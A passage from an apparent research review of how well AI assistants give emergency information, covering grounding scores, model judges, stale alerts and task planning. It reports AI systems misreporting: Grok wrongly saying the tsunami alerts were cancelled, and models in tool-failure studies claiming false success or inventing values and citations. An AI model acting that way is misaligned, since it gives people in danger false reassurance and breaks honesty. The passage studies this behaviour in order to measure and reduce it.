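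$$\text{Precision}=\frac{\sum_i s_i}{\text{number of citations}}\qquad \text{Recall}=\frac{\sum_i s_i}{\text{number of sentences}}$$

Suppose each of the five claims in the flood answer is one sentence, and all except the one about the bus have a citation. The citation for the claim about pets links to a page about parking, although the rule on pets is elsewhere in the plan. That citation gets 0 and the other three get 1 each, so precision is 3/4, or 75%, and recall is 3/5, or 60%. Both are below the grounding score of 80%, because the claim about pets counts as grounded if the plan supports it, even when the link goes to the wrong page.

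The TREC rules can misjudge sentences. A sentence without a citation always gets 0, so "Stay safe" would lower recall even though it needs no source. To save money, the assessors check only the first citation in each sentence, so a misleading second one does not lower the score.

TREC scores completeness separately, and its main measure counts only vital facts, those a good answer must contain. DisastQA's coverage score weights all facts equally, and a rule similar to TREC's would make it more useful for emergencies.

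### People and models as judges

Comparing thousands of claims with their sources takes people a long time, so many researchers have a language model do it. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared one such model, GPT-4o, with trained NIST assessors, using answers from 45 systems on 36 general topics. When the assessors worked from scratch, they and GPT-4o gave the same mark (full, partial or no support) to 56% of 6,742 sentences. The assessors marked 35% of the sentences as having no support, but GPT-4o marked only 18% that way.

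On another 4,165 sentences, the assessors saw GPT-4o's mark before giving their own, and agreement rose to 72%. The topics were different, but some of this increase may be automation bias.

Another person re-examined 537 sentences on which the human assessor and GPT-4o had disagreed, and sided with GPT-4o in about half and with the assessor in about a third. Assessors had sometimes overlooked a statement in the middle or at the end of a passage, and GPT-4o had sometimes ignored the end of a sentence.

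GPT-4o and the assessors agreed much more closely on how to rank the systems, with a correlation above 0.79, where 1 means an identical order. Errors on single sentences partly cancel out over a whole test, so a model judge can be good enough for choosing between two products. This doesn't help an official who has to decide whether to trust a single answer.

An AI judge can also agree with human raters on most claims and still miss most of the errors. *EJAI* (2026) presents an assistant for debates about data centres and environmental justice. Human raters found 9.5% of the claims in a sample of 185 unsupported. GPT-4o agreed with the raters 90.0% of the time but flagged only 3.8% of the claims. The newer GPT-6-Astra agreed less often, 85.1% of the time, but flagged 13.5%. A judge that approved every claim would have agreed with about 90.5% of the raters' labels. When unsupported claims are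 rare, how many of them a judge catches is more informative than its overall agreement.

Cohen's kappa partly corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. In *Healthier LLMs* (2026), a study of public health questions, kappa between a model judge and two human reviewers was about 0.6 to 0.7 for faithfulness, similar to kappa between the reviewers themselves, but near zero for factual consistency. A model may therefore judge reasonably well whether a passage supports a claim, but very poorly whether the facts are right.

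Expert judgment isn't a firm standard either. In *Zephyrus-R1*, Yu, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked three meteorologists to mark 100 claims from weather reports as supported, refuted or neutral, based on a second report on the same weather. Each pair of meteorologists agreed on only 46% to 57% of the claims, and on 10% to 14% one chose supported and the other refuted. The model judge GPT-OSS-120B agreed with individual meteorologists on 37% to 63% of the claims.

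The choice of model judge can change a score more than the choice of assistant. *Responsible Retrieval Augmented Generation for Climate Decision Making from Documents* (Juhasz, Dutia and colleagues, 2024) used several automatic judges to score answers about climate laws and policies. Answers by the 70-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 0.88 out of 1 for faithfulness with a Llama judge and 0.51 with a smaller judge made by Vectara. Models also tended to favour their own text, so the team's prototype shows users separate verdicts from three judges. A faithfulness score is hard to interpret unless its publishers name the judge and report how many errors it misses.

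### Situation reports and storylines

Two studies of humanitarian material avoid this problem by having people check the citations. *A Large-Language-Model Framework for Automated Humanitarian Situation Reporting* (Decostanzi, Mejova and Kalimeri, 2025) describes a system that turns a week's documents about a crisis into a situation report. It groups similar paragraphs, generates questions about each group, searches for the answers and summarises them with citations. The researchers ran it on 1,117 documents about 13 events, including floods in Afghanistan and the war in Sudan. People then checked ten answers per event, which contained 983 claims and 1,146 citations in total.

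The citations fully supported 76.4% of the claims and partly supported another 5.9%. That leaves 17.7% unsupported, although the paper's text gives 13.4%. Answers had 7.6 claims on average, so an answer typically contained at least one unsupported claim. If the unsupported claims were spread at random, only 23% to 34% of the answers would have none. The actual share is probably higher, because the unsupported claims are probably concentrated in the worst answers.

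Some of the faults matter much more than others. The researchers classed 4.3% of the citations as unnecessary, which wastes a few seconds of a reader's time. In another 4.5%, the claim was an inference that the sources did not state outright. The researchers classed 5.1% as incorrect and 3.0% as hallucinated, meaning the content had no basis in any source. If an assistant invents the number of displaced people, supplies could go to the wrong district.

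The abstract also reports that human and model judgements agreed with an F1 score above 0.80. F1 combines the share of good items that a judge finds with the share of its approvals that are correct. These judgements covered which questions to keep and whether answers were relevant, not whether citations were sound. The score is also less impressive than it looks, because people found 86.3% of the answers relevant, so a judge that approved every answer would have scored about 0.93.

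Five humanitarian experts compared this system's reports with those of two other systems. Three of the four who ranked the systems preferred this one, but no system got high ratings for reliability.

In September 2026, some of the same researchers presented a related system in *Verifiable Disaster Storylines and Causal Knowledge Graphs* (Decostanzi, Corbane and colleagues, 2026). They tested it on cholera in Haiti, Hurricane Melissa in the Dominican Republic and the fighting in Syria in late 2024. For each crisis, the system fills in a storyline, a table of 17 fields such as severity, main causes and effects on schools. It runs a separate search for each field. It then makes a graph of causes and effects from the storyline and gives each node and link a short text with citations. Nine people without special expertise judged 391 citations and 261 claims.

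| Part of the output | Citations at least partly relevant | Claims at least partly supported |
|---|---|---|
| Texts for graph nodes | 95.7% | 99.1% |
| Texts for graph links | 92.6% | 98.4% |
| Storylines | 71.7% | 65.4% |
| All parts together | 91.7% | 93.5% |

About a third of the storyline claims had no support, although the overall figures look excellent. The researchers attribute the unsupported claims to the model's tendency to add citations even when the search had found no evidence for a field, instead of entering "Unknown" as it was supposed to.

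Nine domain experts also tried the whole system and gave it an average of 6.56 out of 10 for trust. They rated the citations in the graph as its most useful feature. The lowest trust score, 4, came from an expert who had followed citations to the original documents and found discrepancies. This is only one person, but it suggests that people can trust citations more when they don't open them.

### Claims about cause and effect

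A claim can also depart from its source when one generated text becomes the basis for the next. In the storyline study, experts compared 28 cause-and-effect statements from the graphs with the storylines the model had generated, and found 86.7% at least partly supported. But the storylines often lacked support, so a statement could match its storyline without having a basis in the source documents. The paper's conclusion still describes the statements as "grounded in source material", which this comparison could not establish.

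In *Causal Evidence Extraction and Triangulation in Crisis Reports using Large Language Models*, Zhang and Oussalah (2026) collected 8,029 reports from ReliefWeb, the UN's online library of humanitarian documents, that mention cash assistance. Their system extracts claims about what the assistance achieved. For each claim, it records the type of aid, the outcome, the direction of the effect, the strength of the evidence and the supporting text snippet. To test the system, experts annotated 100 of the reports and found 220 such claims.

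The first problem was that the model Qwen-Plus, given a general instruction, extracted 13.8 claims per report, while the experts found 2.2. Reports cover many kinds of aid, and the model included them all. When it was told to extract only claims about cash assistance, the number fell to 2.8, and the F1 score, here an average over the main parts of a record, rose from 61.4% to 89.8%. Also requiring the supporting snippets raised the score only to 90.7%. The pattern was similar with two other models. Narrowing the question thus improved accuracy much more than requiring evidence did, perhaps because a model can find a genuine quotation for an irrelevant claim.

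These scores depend on an automatic measure of text similarity, which determined whether an extracted claim matched an expert's. The test also covers only one type of aid.

Zhang and Oussalah then combined the extracted claims across types of disaster and source. For food-related outcomes, they estimated that 91% of the reported effects were positive. They point out that they measured what was reported, not the size of the actual effects, so this doesn't mean that cash assistance works 91% of the time. About two thirds of the reports in the expert sample came from aid organisations, some of which were presumably describing their own programmes. If organisations write up their successes more often than their failures, the overall picture would be too favourable even if every extracted claim matched its source.

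### The details that a decision depends on

Almost any document about floods will support a claim as vague as "flooding may affect roads", but that claim doesn't help anyone decide which road to close. Shomee, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) therefore test in *SCORE* whether the sources confirm the specific details in an answer. Most of the group work at Argonne National Laboratory, and two also helped develop WildfireGPT.

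They generated 1,412 questions from templates by combining 40 professions, seven hazards and a list of US locations. A typical question asks how a planner should protect a certain type of infrastructure over the next few decades. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 answered from five research abstracts per question. A model then split each answer into claims, and three model judges voted on four details in each claim: hazard, location, timeline and intensity. For each type of detail, $\bar{s}$ is the share of the claims mentioning it in which the abstracts confirm it. The specificity score is a weighted average:

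$$\text{Specificity}=\frac{0.6\,\bar{s}_{\text{hazard}}+0.2\,\bar{s}_{\text{location}}+0.1\,\bar{s}_{\text{timeline}}+0.1\,\bar{s}_{\text{intensity}}}{\text{sum of the weights used}}$$

If no claim mentions a type of detail, that type is left out of both the numerator and the denominator. An answer with the right hazard and location, an unsupported time and no mention of intensity therefore scores (0.6 + 0.2 + 0)/0.9, or 89%. This may be acceptable for planning a power grid, but a wrong time in an evacuation notice could be deadly.

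If the model leaves out the time, the score rises to 100%. Specificity in this sense measures whether the details in an answer are supported, and doesn't penalise an answer for leaving details out. An agency that chose an assistant on this score alone could end up with one that gives vague answers.

Another test in SCORE is better at detecting vagueness. It changes the hazard or location in a question and measures how much the answer changes. Gemini's answers changed less than GPT-4o's, which suggests they were more generic.

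Ten people also checked 50 answers, two to each answer. They agreed on the hazard 92% of the time but on the timeline only 52%. GPT-4o matched the human labels on 88% of hazards and 45% of timelines. Timing is among the most important details in a warning, and both people and models found it the hardest to check. One answer predicted effects over the "next 30–50 years", a range that appeared in none of the abstracts. The people marked this timeline as supported, and GPT-4o marked it as not applicable. The small model Qwen3-8B marked it as unsupported, which was correct by the framework's own definition.

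### Is a high grounding score reassuring?

There is a good case for judging answers by whether they match the source documents. During a disaster, nobody knows how deep the water is on every road, but anyone can check whether an answer matches the county's plan. This check also catches errors that the assistant introduces. The remaining errors are in the documents, where officials would have to correct them anyway, and one correction fixes the answer for every user. Juhasz and colleagues reason similarly, treating laws and policies as reliable sources and wanting the model to stay strictly within them. This reasoning is convincing for questions about what a law or plan contains, because an answer that is faithful to the document is then also correct.

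The opposing case is that a well-grounded answer can leave out most of what matters. The best evidence for it comes from *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (Kumar, 2026), which compared 121 professional situation reports with 261 that language models generated from Twitter posts about the same five disasters. On Cyclone Idai, one model judge found that the best set of generated reports covered 15 standard topics about as fully as the professional reports did, but three other judges found that the professional reports covered them more fully.

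The generated reports also kept close to their sources. For the three main disasters, 85% to 90% of the figures in these reports appeared in that day's posts. But the generated reports contained only 5% to 11% of the figures in official reports from the same day. Most of the official figures weren't in the posts, so a better model could not have recovered them from that material. The posts were a small, English-language sample, and a figure that is missing from an official report isn't necessarily false. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the generated reports were incomplete than that they were wrong.

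There is less direct evidence about grounded answers that are wrong. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a small study of an assistant for university policies, people rated the answers 1.63 out of 2 for groundedness but only 1.24 for correctness. The assistant ran on a very small model and did not cover disasters, so the gap may be a different size in emergency work.

The opposing case is stronger for most emergency questions, because they are about the situation and not about a document. A high score for the flood answer would mean that the assistant had invented little, but it would not show whether Mill Road was dry. A low score is a problem for either type of question, and the humanitarian systems still fall short of a perfect score. About one in six claims in the generated situation reports had no support, and one in three in the storylines.

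## What happens when the current warning is missing or out of date?

Grounding checks can't detect an outdated source or a missing alert. Both are likely during a disaster, because official guidance can change several times in an evening. An assistant may have no connection to the alerts, read an old page, or find the right page only if the user uses the right words. It may also treat a test message as a real warning, or reach a length limit before its answer is complete.

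### Nineteen hours of tsunami alerts

At 1:25 pm Hawaii time on 29 July 2025, a very strong earthquake struck off the Kamchatka peninsula in eastern Russia. The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center (2025), which issues tsunami alerts for Hawaii, sent 20 messages to the state's emergency managers over the next 19 and a half hours. The table lists the main changes in these messages and, for each, the mistake an assistant would have made by relying on the previous stage.

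| Hawaii time | Official status | Stale answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1:33 pm | Watch: the center is investigating whether Hawaii is in danger | |
| 2:43 pm | Warning: damage is possible on every coast, and the first wave should arrive at 7:17 pm | "Officials don't know yet whether there is a threat" |
| 8:00 pm | Warning: waves are hitting the islands | "The first wave is still on its way" |
| 10:38 pm | Advisory: waves still endanger swimmers, boaters and people near the shore | "A tsunami warning is in effect" |
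| 8:58 am | No alert | "A tsunami advisory is in effect" |

Some of these stale answers are much more dangerous than others. At 3 pm, an answer based on the watch might have led a family to wait for news when they should have been getting ready to leave. By then the warning called for urgent action, and at 4:32 pm the U.S. Coast Guard sent port and boat operators its *USCG MSIB Tsunami Evacuation Order* (2025). At 11 pm, an answer based on the warning would only have kept people away from the shore longer than necessary.

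Local guidance changed even faster. The Kauai Emergency Management Agency's *10:50 P.M., July 29, County of Kaua‘i, Tsunami Warning Downgraded* (2025) told evacuees not to return. Thirty-five minutes later, at 11:25 pm, a correction to the agency's *11:15 P.M., July 29, County of Kaua‘i, Tsunami Warning downgraded* (2025) stated that evacuations were no longer required. The two releases have nearly the same title and share several sentences, so a search that ranks passages by similarity of meaning would have little basis for ranking the later one higher, and an assistant also needs to compare the times.

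Both releases also state that "a tsunami is not expected to strike the State of Hawai'i", although the warning center had already recorded water 3.9 feet above its normal level at Hanalei on Kauai and 5.7 feet above at Kahului on Maui. The agency presumably meant it expected no further destructive waves. An assistant that quoted only that statement would have quoted an official and very recent source accurately, but its user could have concluded that there had been no tsunami.

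*AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that* (Beaty, 2025) reports that Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, told users during these hours that the alerts had been cancelled. In Hawaii, this was false until 8:58 the next morning, because an advisory remained active after the warning ended at 10:38 pm. The false reassurance gave people a reason to go back to the beach.

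Beaty doesn't quote Grok's answers or say when and where users received them, so the cause is unclear. Grok may have found an old page, a cancellation for another coast or a false post. AI-generated videos of giant waves, some with millions of views, were spreading on social media at the same time. A chatbot that searches social media for current news can find recent but false posts, so a recent date alone doesn't make a source reliable.

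### Ask CAL FIRE

California's wildfire chatbot, Ask CAL FIRE, shows that an assistant can be out of date even when it uses only official pages. When the state launched it in May 2025, Governor Newsom's office (2025) promised "near-real-time emergency information" in 70 languages. The chatbot, built by Citibot, answers from the fire agency's main website and its wildfire preparedness site.

Journalists at The Markup, which is part of CalMatters, tested it the following month and asked whether the Ranch Fire in San Bernardino County was contained. *California's fire protection agency made an AI chatbot* reports that the chatbot said the "latest" update, from 10 June, put containment at 50%. That update was six days old, and containment had reached 85%. The journalists did not class the answer as incorrect, and in a narrow sense they were right, because the figure was correct for the date the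 chatbot gave. A careful reader could have noticed the date, but the word "latest" suggested that there was no newer update.

This mistake made the fire look worse than it was. The same delay would be more dangerous early in a fire, when an old page might still show a small fire far from any houses.

In the test, small changes in wording could also make the chatbot fail. "What should I have in my evacuation kit?" produced a list of supplies. When the journalists asked about a "go bag", a "wildfire ready kit" or a "fire preparedness kit", they got only a link to the preparedness site, sometimes with a statement that the chatbot wasn't sure. The site contains the list and two of those three phrases, so this was probably a retrieval error. Mila Gascó-Hernandez, who studies government chatbots at the University at Albany, said people facing a fire won't stop to think about the best way to phrase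 a question.

The most serious gap was the missing evacuation orders. Issac Sanchez, a communications official at the agency, agreed that users could reasonably expect the chatbot to report them. He thought that if a fire had no orders, the chatbot should say "there doesn't appear to be any evacuations associated with this incident". This is a good answer only if the software has just checked a complete list of orders.

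Ask CAL FIRE was still in service in 2026. In a post that was online by late August, CAL FIRE advertised the chatbot for questions about active fires and preparedness, but told people to follow their sheriff and local emergency office for evacuation orders. In October 2026, the map on the website's *Incidents* page had a layer with official evacuation orders and warnings, although a map layer is harder for a chatbot to search than a page of text.

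Sending people to the sheriff is safer than guessing, and it accurately reflects what the tool is for. But the notice helps only people who have read the post. There appears to be no published retest of the chatbot, so it is unclear whether its answers include the same advice or whether its fire data are now up to date. The agency planned to keep the chatbot until at least 2027.

### A replay of real weather alerts

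Cases like these show that false reassurance happens, but not how often. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, 2026) provides the best available estimate. Fadurudeen had built Stormwise, an assistant that gives advice on preparing for severe weather. While trying it out in Tucson during a flash flood warning, he compared it with a version that received only the season and the current weather. That version stated that no alerts were active, although the National Weather Service had issued two.

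To measure the problem, he used a replay test, which records real events as they happen and later runs them through the assistant. The recording has to happen live because the Weather Service's feed shows mainly the alerts that are active at that moment. For four days in October 2026, his software checked the feed for 67 cities every ten minutes and stored the weather there every hour. He then froze 117 of these snapshots as test cases:

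- 69 cases from US cities with an active alert
- 32 quiet cases from US cities with no active alert
- 16 cases from cities outside the United States, which the Weather Service does not cover

Five versions of the assistant answered every case, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The full version received the real alerts and Stormwise's normal prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every question. The second received the alerts and a neutral prompt with no special instructions for quiet days. The third received the neutral prompt but no alerts. The fourth also received no alerts, and its prompt instructed the model to say that it couldn't see them and to refer users to official sources. The fifth received only a question asking what to do to prepare in the given city.

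In every version except the bare question, the model had to fill in a form with the main concern, a severity from "none" to "extreme", a list of steps and its reasoning. Fadurudeen read all 342 answers to the alert cases and sorted them into categories without seeing which version had produced them. He counted an answer as false reassurance if it denied the alert or the hazard. For the quiet cases, he counted any severity above "none" as a false alarm, and also reported a stricter count that included only "moderate" or above.

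| Version | False reassurance during alerts | Any alarm on quiet days | "Moderate" or higher on quiet days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts, normal prompt | 0 of 66 (0%) | 0% | 0% |
| Alerts, neutral prompt | 0 of 69 (0%) | 87.5% | 3.1% |
| No alerts, neutral prompt | 26 of 69 (37.7%) | 96.9% | 46.9% |
| No alerts, told to admit it | 31 of 69 (44.9%) | 100% | 46.9% |
| Bare question | 0 of 69 (0%) | No rating | No rating |

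The zero for the bare question can't be used to judge safety, because in every alert case the model only asked what the user was preparing for.

#### What the alerts changed

With the neutral prompt, adding access to the alerts removed all 26 cases of false reassurance and created none. Everything else stayed the same, so this is strong evidence that the alerts made the difference. The true rate of false reassurance with alerts may still be above zero. The 95% confidence interval for the full version reaches 5.5%, or about one answer in 18.

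None of the falsely reassuring answers said outright that no alert existed, as in Tucson. They described calm conditions or said there was no immediate threat. Stormwise's normal form includes the example phrase "no active alerts right now", which Fadurudeen removed from the neutral versions because it might influence the result. He did not test the normal prompt and form without alerts. That combination may be the most important for a deployed system, because the normal prompt tells the model to say plainly when there are no alerts. If the feed failed and returned an empty list, the model could follow that instruction and confidently report that there were no alerts.

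In the full version, none of the 66 answers gave false reassurance, but three played down the alert, four dealt with a different hazard and one gave no real guidance. Fadurudeen did not score the quality of the advice, so an answer that named the flood warning and then recommended a dangerous road would have passed. The model received only a headline and a few basic details of each alert, without the official instructions.

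#### How much depends on the categories

The full version's rate of zero depends partly on how Fadurudeen defined false reassurance. When he first sorted its answers into two groups, he marked six of the 66 (9.1%) as false reassurance. On rereading, he found that all six named the real alert or hazard, though some played it down. He then wrote a more detailed set of seven categories and applied it to every answer, and the rate fell to zero. Writing the categories after seeing the first result made a favourable result easier to reach, and he was both the system's developer and the only rater.

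Distinguishing between false reassurance and playing down an alert is reasonable, though a resident might not care about the difference. If both count as false reassurance, the rate is 4.5% for the full version, 1.4% for the version with alerts and the neutral prompt, and 48% and 49% for the two versions without alerts. The rate is still much lower with alerts under this broader definition. A second rater would probably change some labels, but ordinary disagreements seem unlikely to close a gap that large.

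The main doubt is whether the result applies to more dangerous events. None of the alerts was rated "extreme", the highest severity, and only nine were "severe". Coastal alerts made up 21 of the 69 cases, and there were almost no tornado, hurricane, heat or fire alerts. Fadurudeen's computer was also asleep for 77% of the recording period, so he probably missed many short warnings. A model might be less likely to describe conditions as calm if its weather data showed a violent storm. But local weather data might show very little sign of a flash flood that starts upstream or a fire beyond the next ridge.

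#### Quiet days

With the alerts and the neutral prompt, the model raised some alarm in 28 of the 32 quiet cases, but 27 of those ratings were only "minor". At the stricter threshold, only one case (3.1%) counted as an alarm. A "minor" rating may be reasonable, since strong wind or heavy rain can cause trouble without meeting the Weather Service's criteria for an alert. The versions without alerts did much worse, rating nearly half of the quiet cases "moderate".

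Those versions therefore produced both false alarms and false reassurance. This is partly because the test checks a different part of the answer for each. Suppose an answer rates the concern as "minor" and describes conditions as calm. On a quiet day, the "minor" rating makes it a false alarm. During a flood warning, the word "calm" could make the same answer false reassurance. Without the alerts, the model had little basis for telling a quiet day from one with a flood warning.

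In a follow-up with a hypothesis fixed in advance, Fadurudeen tested a one-sentence instruction from the normal prompt to state plainly and briefly when there were no active alerts, and not to invent urgency. Adding it to the neutral prompt cut the rate of any alarm on quiet days from 87.5% to 31.3%. Removing it from the normal prompt raised the rate only from 0% to 3.1%, so something else in that prompt must have had much the same effect. Developers can therefore reduce needless alarm by adding one instruction, but they can't assume it will have the same effect in every prompt. The follow-up did not establish whether the instruction affects false reassurance, because Fadurudeen did not read those answers by hand and his automatic scoring was unreliable.

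### Does it help to make the model admit what it can't see?

The most surprising result was that the disclosure instruction didn't reduce false reassurance. The rate was higher with the instruction (44.9%) than without it (37.7%), but the difference is small enough to be chance, so the instruction may not have made things worse. It was clearly no substitute for the alerts, though. The assistant said it couldn't see the alerts in only 12 of the 69 answers, although the prompt asked for this every time.

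Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, got the opposite result. They gave six models 100 tasks in which a tool had already failed, such as a web page that had not loaded, a missing attachment or old data. People then checked 3,600 answers for false success (a claim that an action had worked when it had not). With an ordinary prompt, 22.8% of the answers contained such a claim. An instruction to disclose the problem and make no unsupported claims cut this to 9.3%. When the model had to fill in four fields (status, evidence, limitation and next action), the rate fell to 0.8%. For Claude Sonnet 5, a newer relative of the model in the replay test, the three rates were 34.0%, 3.0% and 0%.

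Fadurudeen suggests that the difference may lie in what the model was given. In *Failure-Transparent Agents* it was given an error, while in the replay test the alerts were missing. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) provide good evidence that this matters in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*. They tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on 688 questions about fictional systems, such as bank accounts, sensors and weather services, in which the tool never returned a usable value. They counted an answer as dishonest if it gave an unsupported value or a made-up reason for not giving one.

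| What the tool returned | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|
| An error or a timeout, marked as an error | 0% |
| An empty result, marked as successful | 8.1% |
| Outdated or unavailable data, marked as successful | 18.6% |
| A blacked-out value, marked as successful | 45.3% |

The gap's visibility can't be the whole explanation, because the disclosure prompt in the replay test told the model that it couldn't see live alerts. Another likely cause is the form the model had to fill in, which had no field for limitations and a severity scale that ran from "none" to "extreme" with no option for "unknown". In the first three models Zhu and colleagues tested, 85% of answers to forced-choice tasks contained a false success claim under the ordinary prompt, while neutral and urgent requests produced almost none. The tasks differed in content as well as wording, so this comparison only suggests that forcing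 a choice increases false claims.

Sethi and colleagues' remedy fits the same explanation. When they required the model to begin each answer with a line stating whether retrieval had worked or failed, dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. The rate stayed at 4.5% or more when they told the model to check the tool's output but gave it no way to report a failure. A required field may work better than a general request for honesty because it gives the model a definite place to report the problem. But both studies used artificial tasks, and Sethi and colleagues checked their model judge against only 30 human labels.

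The studies also count different things as mistakes. The replay assistant without alerts still received the current weather. If the sky over Tucson is clear, "conditions are calm" may accurately summarize all the information the model has, and neither of the tool-failure studies would necessarily count it as a fabrication. It is false reassurance only because a flood warning is active. An instruction that prevents invented facts could therefore fail to prevent this error. No one has yet compared results on the replay test with and without a required status field.

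#### An empty list can mean two things

A status field works only if the software can fill it in correctly. An empty list from an alert feed may mean that there are no alerts, or that the software sent the wrong coordinates. Sethi and colleagues could treat every empty result as a failure, but an empty list of weather alerts is usually correct, and a model that reported a failure each time could never tell users that there were no alerts.

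The surrounding software is the better place to solve this. It can record whether the request succeeded, which location it covered and when the data arrived, and pass this to the model. *ToolRobustBench* (2026), a study of how models handle faulty tools, recommends giving models similar information about a result's origin, age and status. Fadurudeen likewise wants assistants to distinguish "no alert found" from "alerts not checked". Stormwise already does this for foreign cities by marking them as unsupported instead of passing an empty list to the model. A resident might then be told either "The Weather Service listed no alerts for your address at 3:05 pm" or "I couldn't check for alerts, so please look at the county's page now".

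### Test messages and answers cut short

An assistant with a working alert feed can still pass on a warning that isn't real. The Weather Service regularly sends test messages through the same system as its alerts and marks them "Test" in a status field. All ten tsunami cases in an early version of Fadurudeen's data set were tests. He noticed only because the model had correctly treated one as a test, and he then kept only alerts marked "Actual".

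The version of Stormwise he studied did not check the field either, so it could have presented a test to a user as a real tsunami warning. This problem predates language models. Fortune's *New York City Is Warned of an Impending Tsunami* (2018) describes a routine test that reached phones on the US East Coast as a false warning. A rule that discards every message not marked "Actual" is simple and works the same way every time, so there is no good reason to leave the decision to the model.

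Stormwise also had the opposite problem, in which a real alert produced no guidance. Four of the 585 calls in the main test failed because required fields were missing. Three of these were alert cases, one in Phoenix and two in Los Angeles. Stormwise limited each answer to 500 tokens, the short pieces of text that models generate. When Fadurudeen reran the failed cases, they succeeded but used 439 to 488 tokens, close to the limit. He infers that the original answers exceeded it.

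All three failures in the 69 alert cases (4.3%) happened in the full version, which gave no false reassurance. Complicated situations with several alerts need longer answers, so a tight length limit is most likely to cause a failure when the user has the most to deal with. With an error message, the user would at least know to look elsewhere. Displaying an incomplete answer as though it were finished could be worse, because the missing part might be the instruction to leave. Fadurudeen proposed a higher limit, which would be an easy change.

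### False reassurance against false alarm

If false reassurance can kill people, it may seem best to make an assistant warn whenever there is any doubt. Decision theory offers a simple way to think about this. Let $p$ be the probability that the user is in danger, $L$ the harm from failing to warn someone who is, and $C$ the cost of warning someone who isn't. Warning is the better choice when

$$pL>(1-p)C,\quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p>\frac{C}{C+L}$$

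If a missed warning is 99 times as harmful as an unnecessary one, the assistant should warn whenever the probability of danger is above 1%. This supports a strong bias towards warning when a fire is nearby and the information is incomplete.

Still, people ask about the weather on many more quiet days than dangerous ones, so even a modest false alarm rate can produce many false alarms. If users asked 1,000 questions, 50 of them during an active alert, then at the rates in the replay test the assistant without alerts would give about 19 falsely reassuring answers and about 445 false alarms at the "moderate" level or above. With alerts and the neutral prompt, it would give no falsely reassuring answers and about 30 false alarms. This is only an illustration, but it shows that better data can reduce both errors at once. Making the assistant more cautious to compensate for missing alerts would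 leave users with warnings that carry little information.

#### Do people stop listening?

The cost $C$ depends partly on whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings (the "cry wolf" effect). The evidence is mixed. Fadurudeen cites two studies of U.S. tornado warnings. Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that a county's actual false alarm rate did not predict how many false alarms people thought they had experienced, but did predict how they responded to warnings. Lim and colleagues (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the Southeast and concluded that fears of a cry wolf effect may be exaggerated.

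The studies conflict less than they may seem to, because false alarms could have some effect on behaviour without making people ignore every warning. Trainor and colleagues' finding is a good reason not to dismiss that risk, but Lim and colleagues' finding is a good reason not to delay a serious warning just to protect an agency's reputation. Avoiding delay seems more important when lives may be at stake.

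It is much less clear how far either study applies to AI assistants. Official tornado warnings are fairly rare and come from an agency that people know. An assistant can raise a minor alarm every time someone asks about the weather, and users could stop opening it without losing trust in the Weather Service. They could also come to trust official warnings less when they receive them through the assistant. The replay test had no users, so it can't show which of these would happen.

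Trainor and colleagues also found that people define false alarms in very different ways. In December 2024, a tsunami warning led the San Francisco Bay Area's rail operator to temporarily close its tunnel under the bay. After the threat had passed, a San Francisco fire captain told KQED that residents should not dismiss the day as a false alarm, since it had shown them how ready they were to evacuate. An assistant would have been right to pass on this warning while it was active, whatever happened later, but repeating it after the cancellation would have been a false alarm caused by outdated data.

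Officials can also create inaccurate warnings with AI. *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026) describes a case from October 2026, when Hurricane Isaias hit the Gulf Coast. A county emergency manager in Alabama used a chatbot to make a graphic of where a jet of very strong wind might strike, to get local partners to pay attention to the risk. The graphic was meteorologically wrong, according to emergency management expert Laura Myers, who heard about it from a meteorologist. An assistant that retrieves such a graphic can pass the error on to anyone who asks.

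## Can an assistant break an emergency down into the right tasks?

An official who learns that a flood is coming may have to organise dozens of people, vehicles and buildings before the water arrives. Task decomposition means breaking that work into steps, ordering them and deciding who is responsible for each. An assistant can get this wrong even if everything it has retrieved is accurate and up to date.

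### What a correct plan needs

Suppose a river will flood a care home at 6 pm, and at noon an official asks an assistant for a plan to evacuate its 40 residents. The table lists five requirements for the plan, each with an error that would violate it.

| Requirement | Example of an error |
|---|---|
| All the needed steps | Nobody packs the residents' medicines |
| No harmful steps | Staff switch off the power at 1 pm, which stops the lift and the oxygen machines |
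| The right order | The vans leave before another home has confirmed that it has beds |
| The right agency | School-bus drivers, not ambulance crews, move the bedridden residents |
| Resources that exist | The plan uses six wheelchair vans, but the county has two |

A grounding check could miss all five errors, for instance if the county's own flood plan recommends switching off the power.

Some researchers have turned similar requirements into scoring rules. *GeoFaham* (2026), which presents a team of AI agents that analyse maps and satellite data after disasters, gives full credit to any logically sound sequence of steps. This is sensible because an emergency often has more than one good plan. A plan loses marks if it lacks a step that others depend on, puts dependent steps in an invalid order, or gives an agent a job it can't do. Extra steps lose no marks unless they are harmful or unsupported.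 But the rules concern software agents, so they don't cover whether a van is available. *A task-oriented framework for dynamic generation of public health emergency plans* comes closer to what an official needs, since it links each task to a responsible body as a basis for allocating resources.

### RAPTOR-AI and its score of 0.75

*RAPTOR-AI for Disaster OODA Loop* (Yasuno, 2026) reports one of the few published scores for how well a retrieval-augmented assistant breaks a problem into tasks. The OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) is a tactical model of decision-making. Yasuno built the system from 46 documents about tsunamis, totaling 2,378 pages in Japanese and English.

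The software cuts the text into overlapping passages, generates captions for the images and groups related material. A language model then summarises each group. The result is a tree with 4,250 items at the bottom, 18 summaries above them and one summary of the whole collection at the top. The software can use the passages to answer narrow questions and the summaries to answer broad ones. RAPTOR, the system's forerunner, builds this kind of tree from text alone.

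RAPTOR-AI also has a controller that chooses how to search. It estimates the probability $P(s)$ that a question is factual, procedural, analytical or a request to synthesise several sources, and then calculates the entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

$$H=-\sum_{s}P(s)\log P(s)$$

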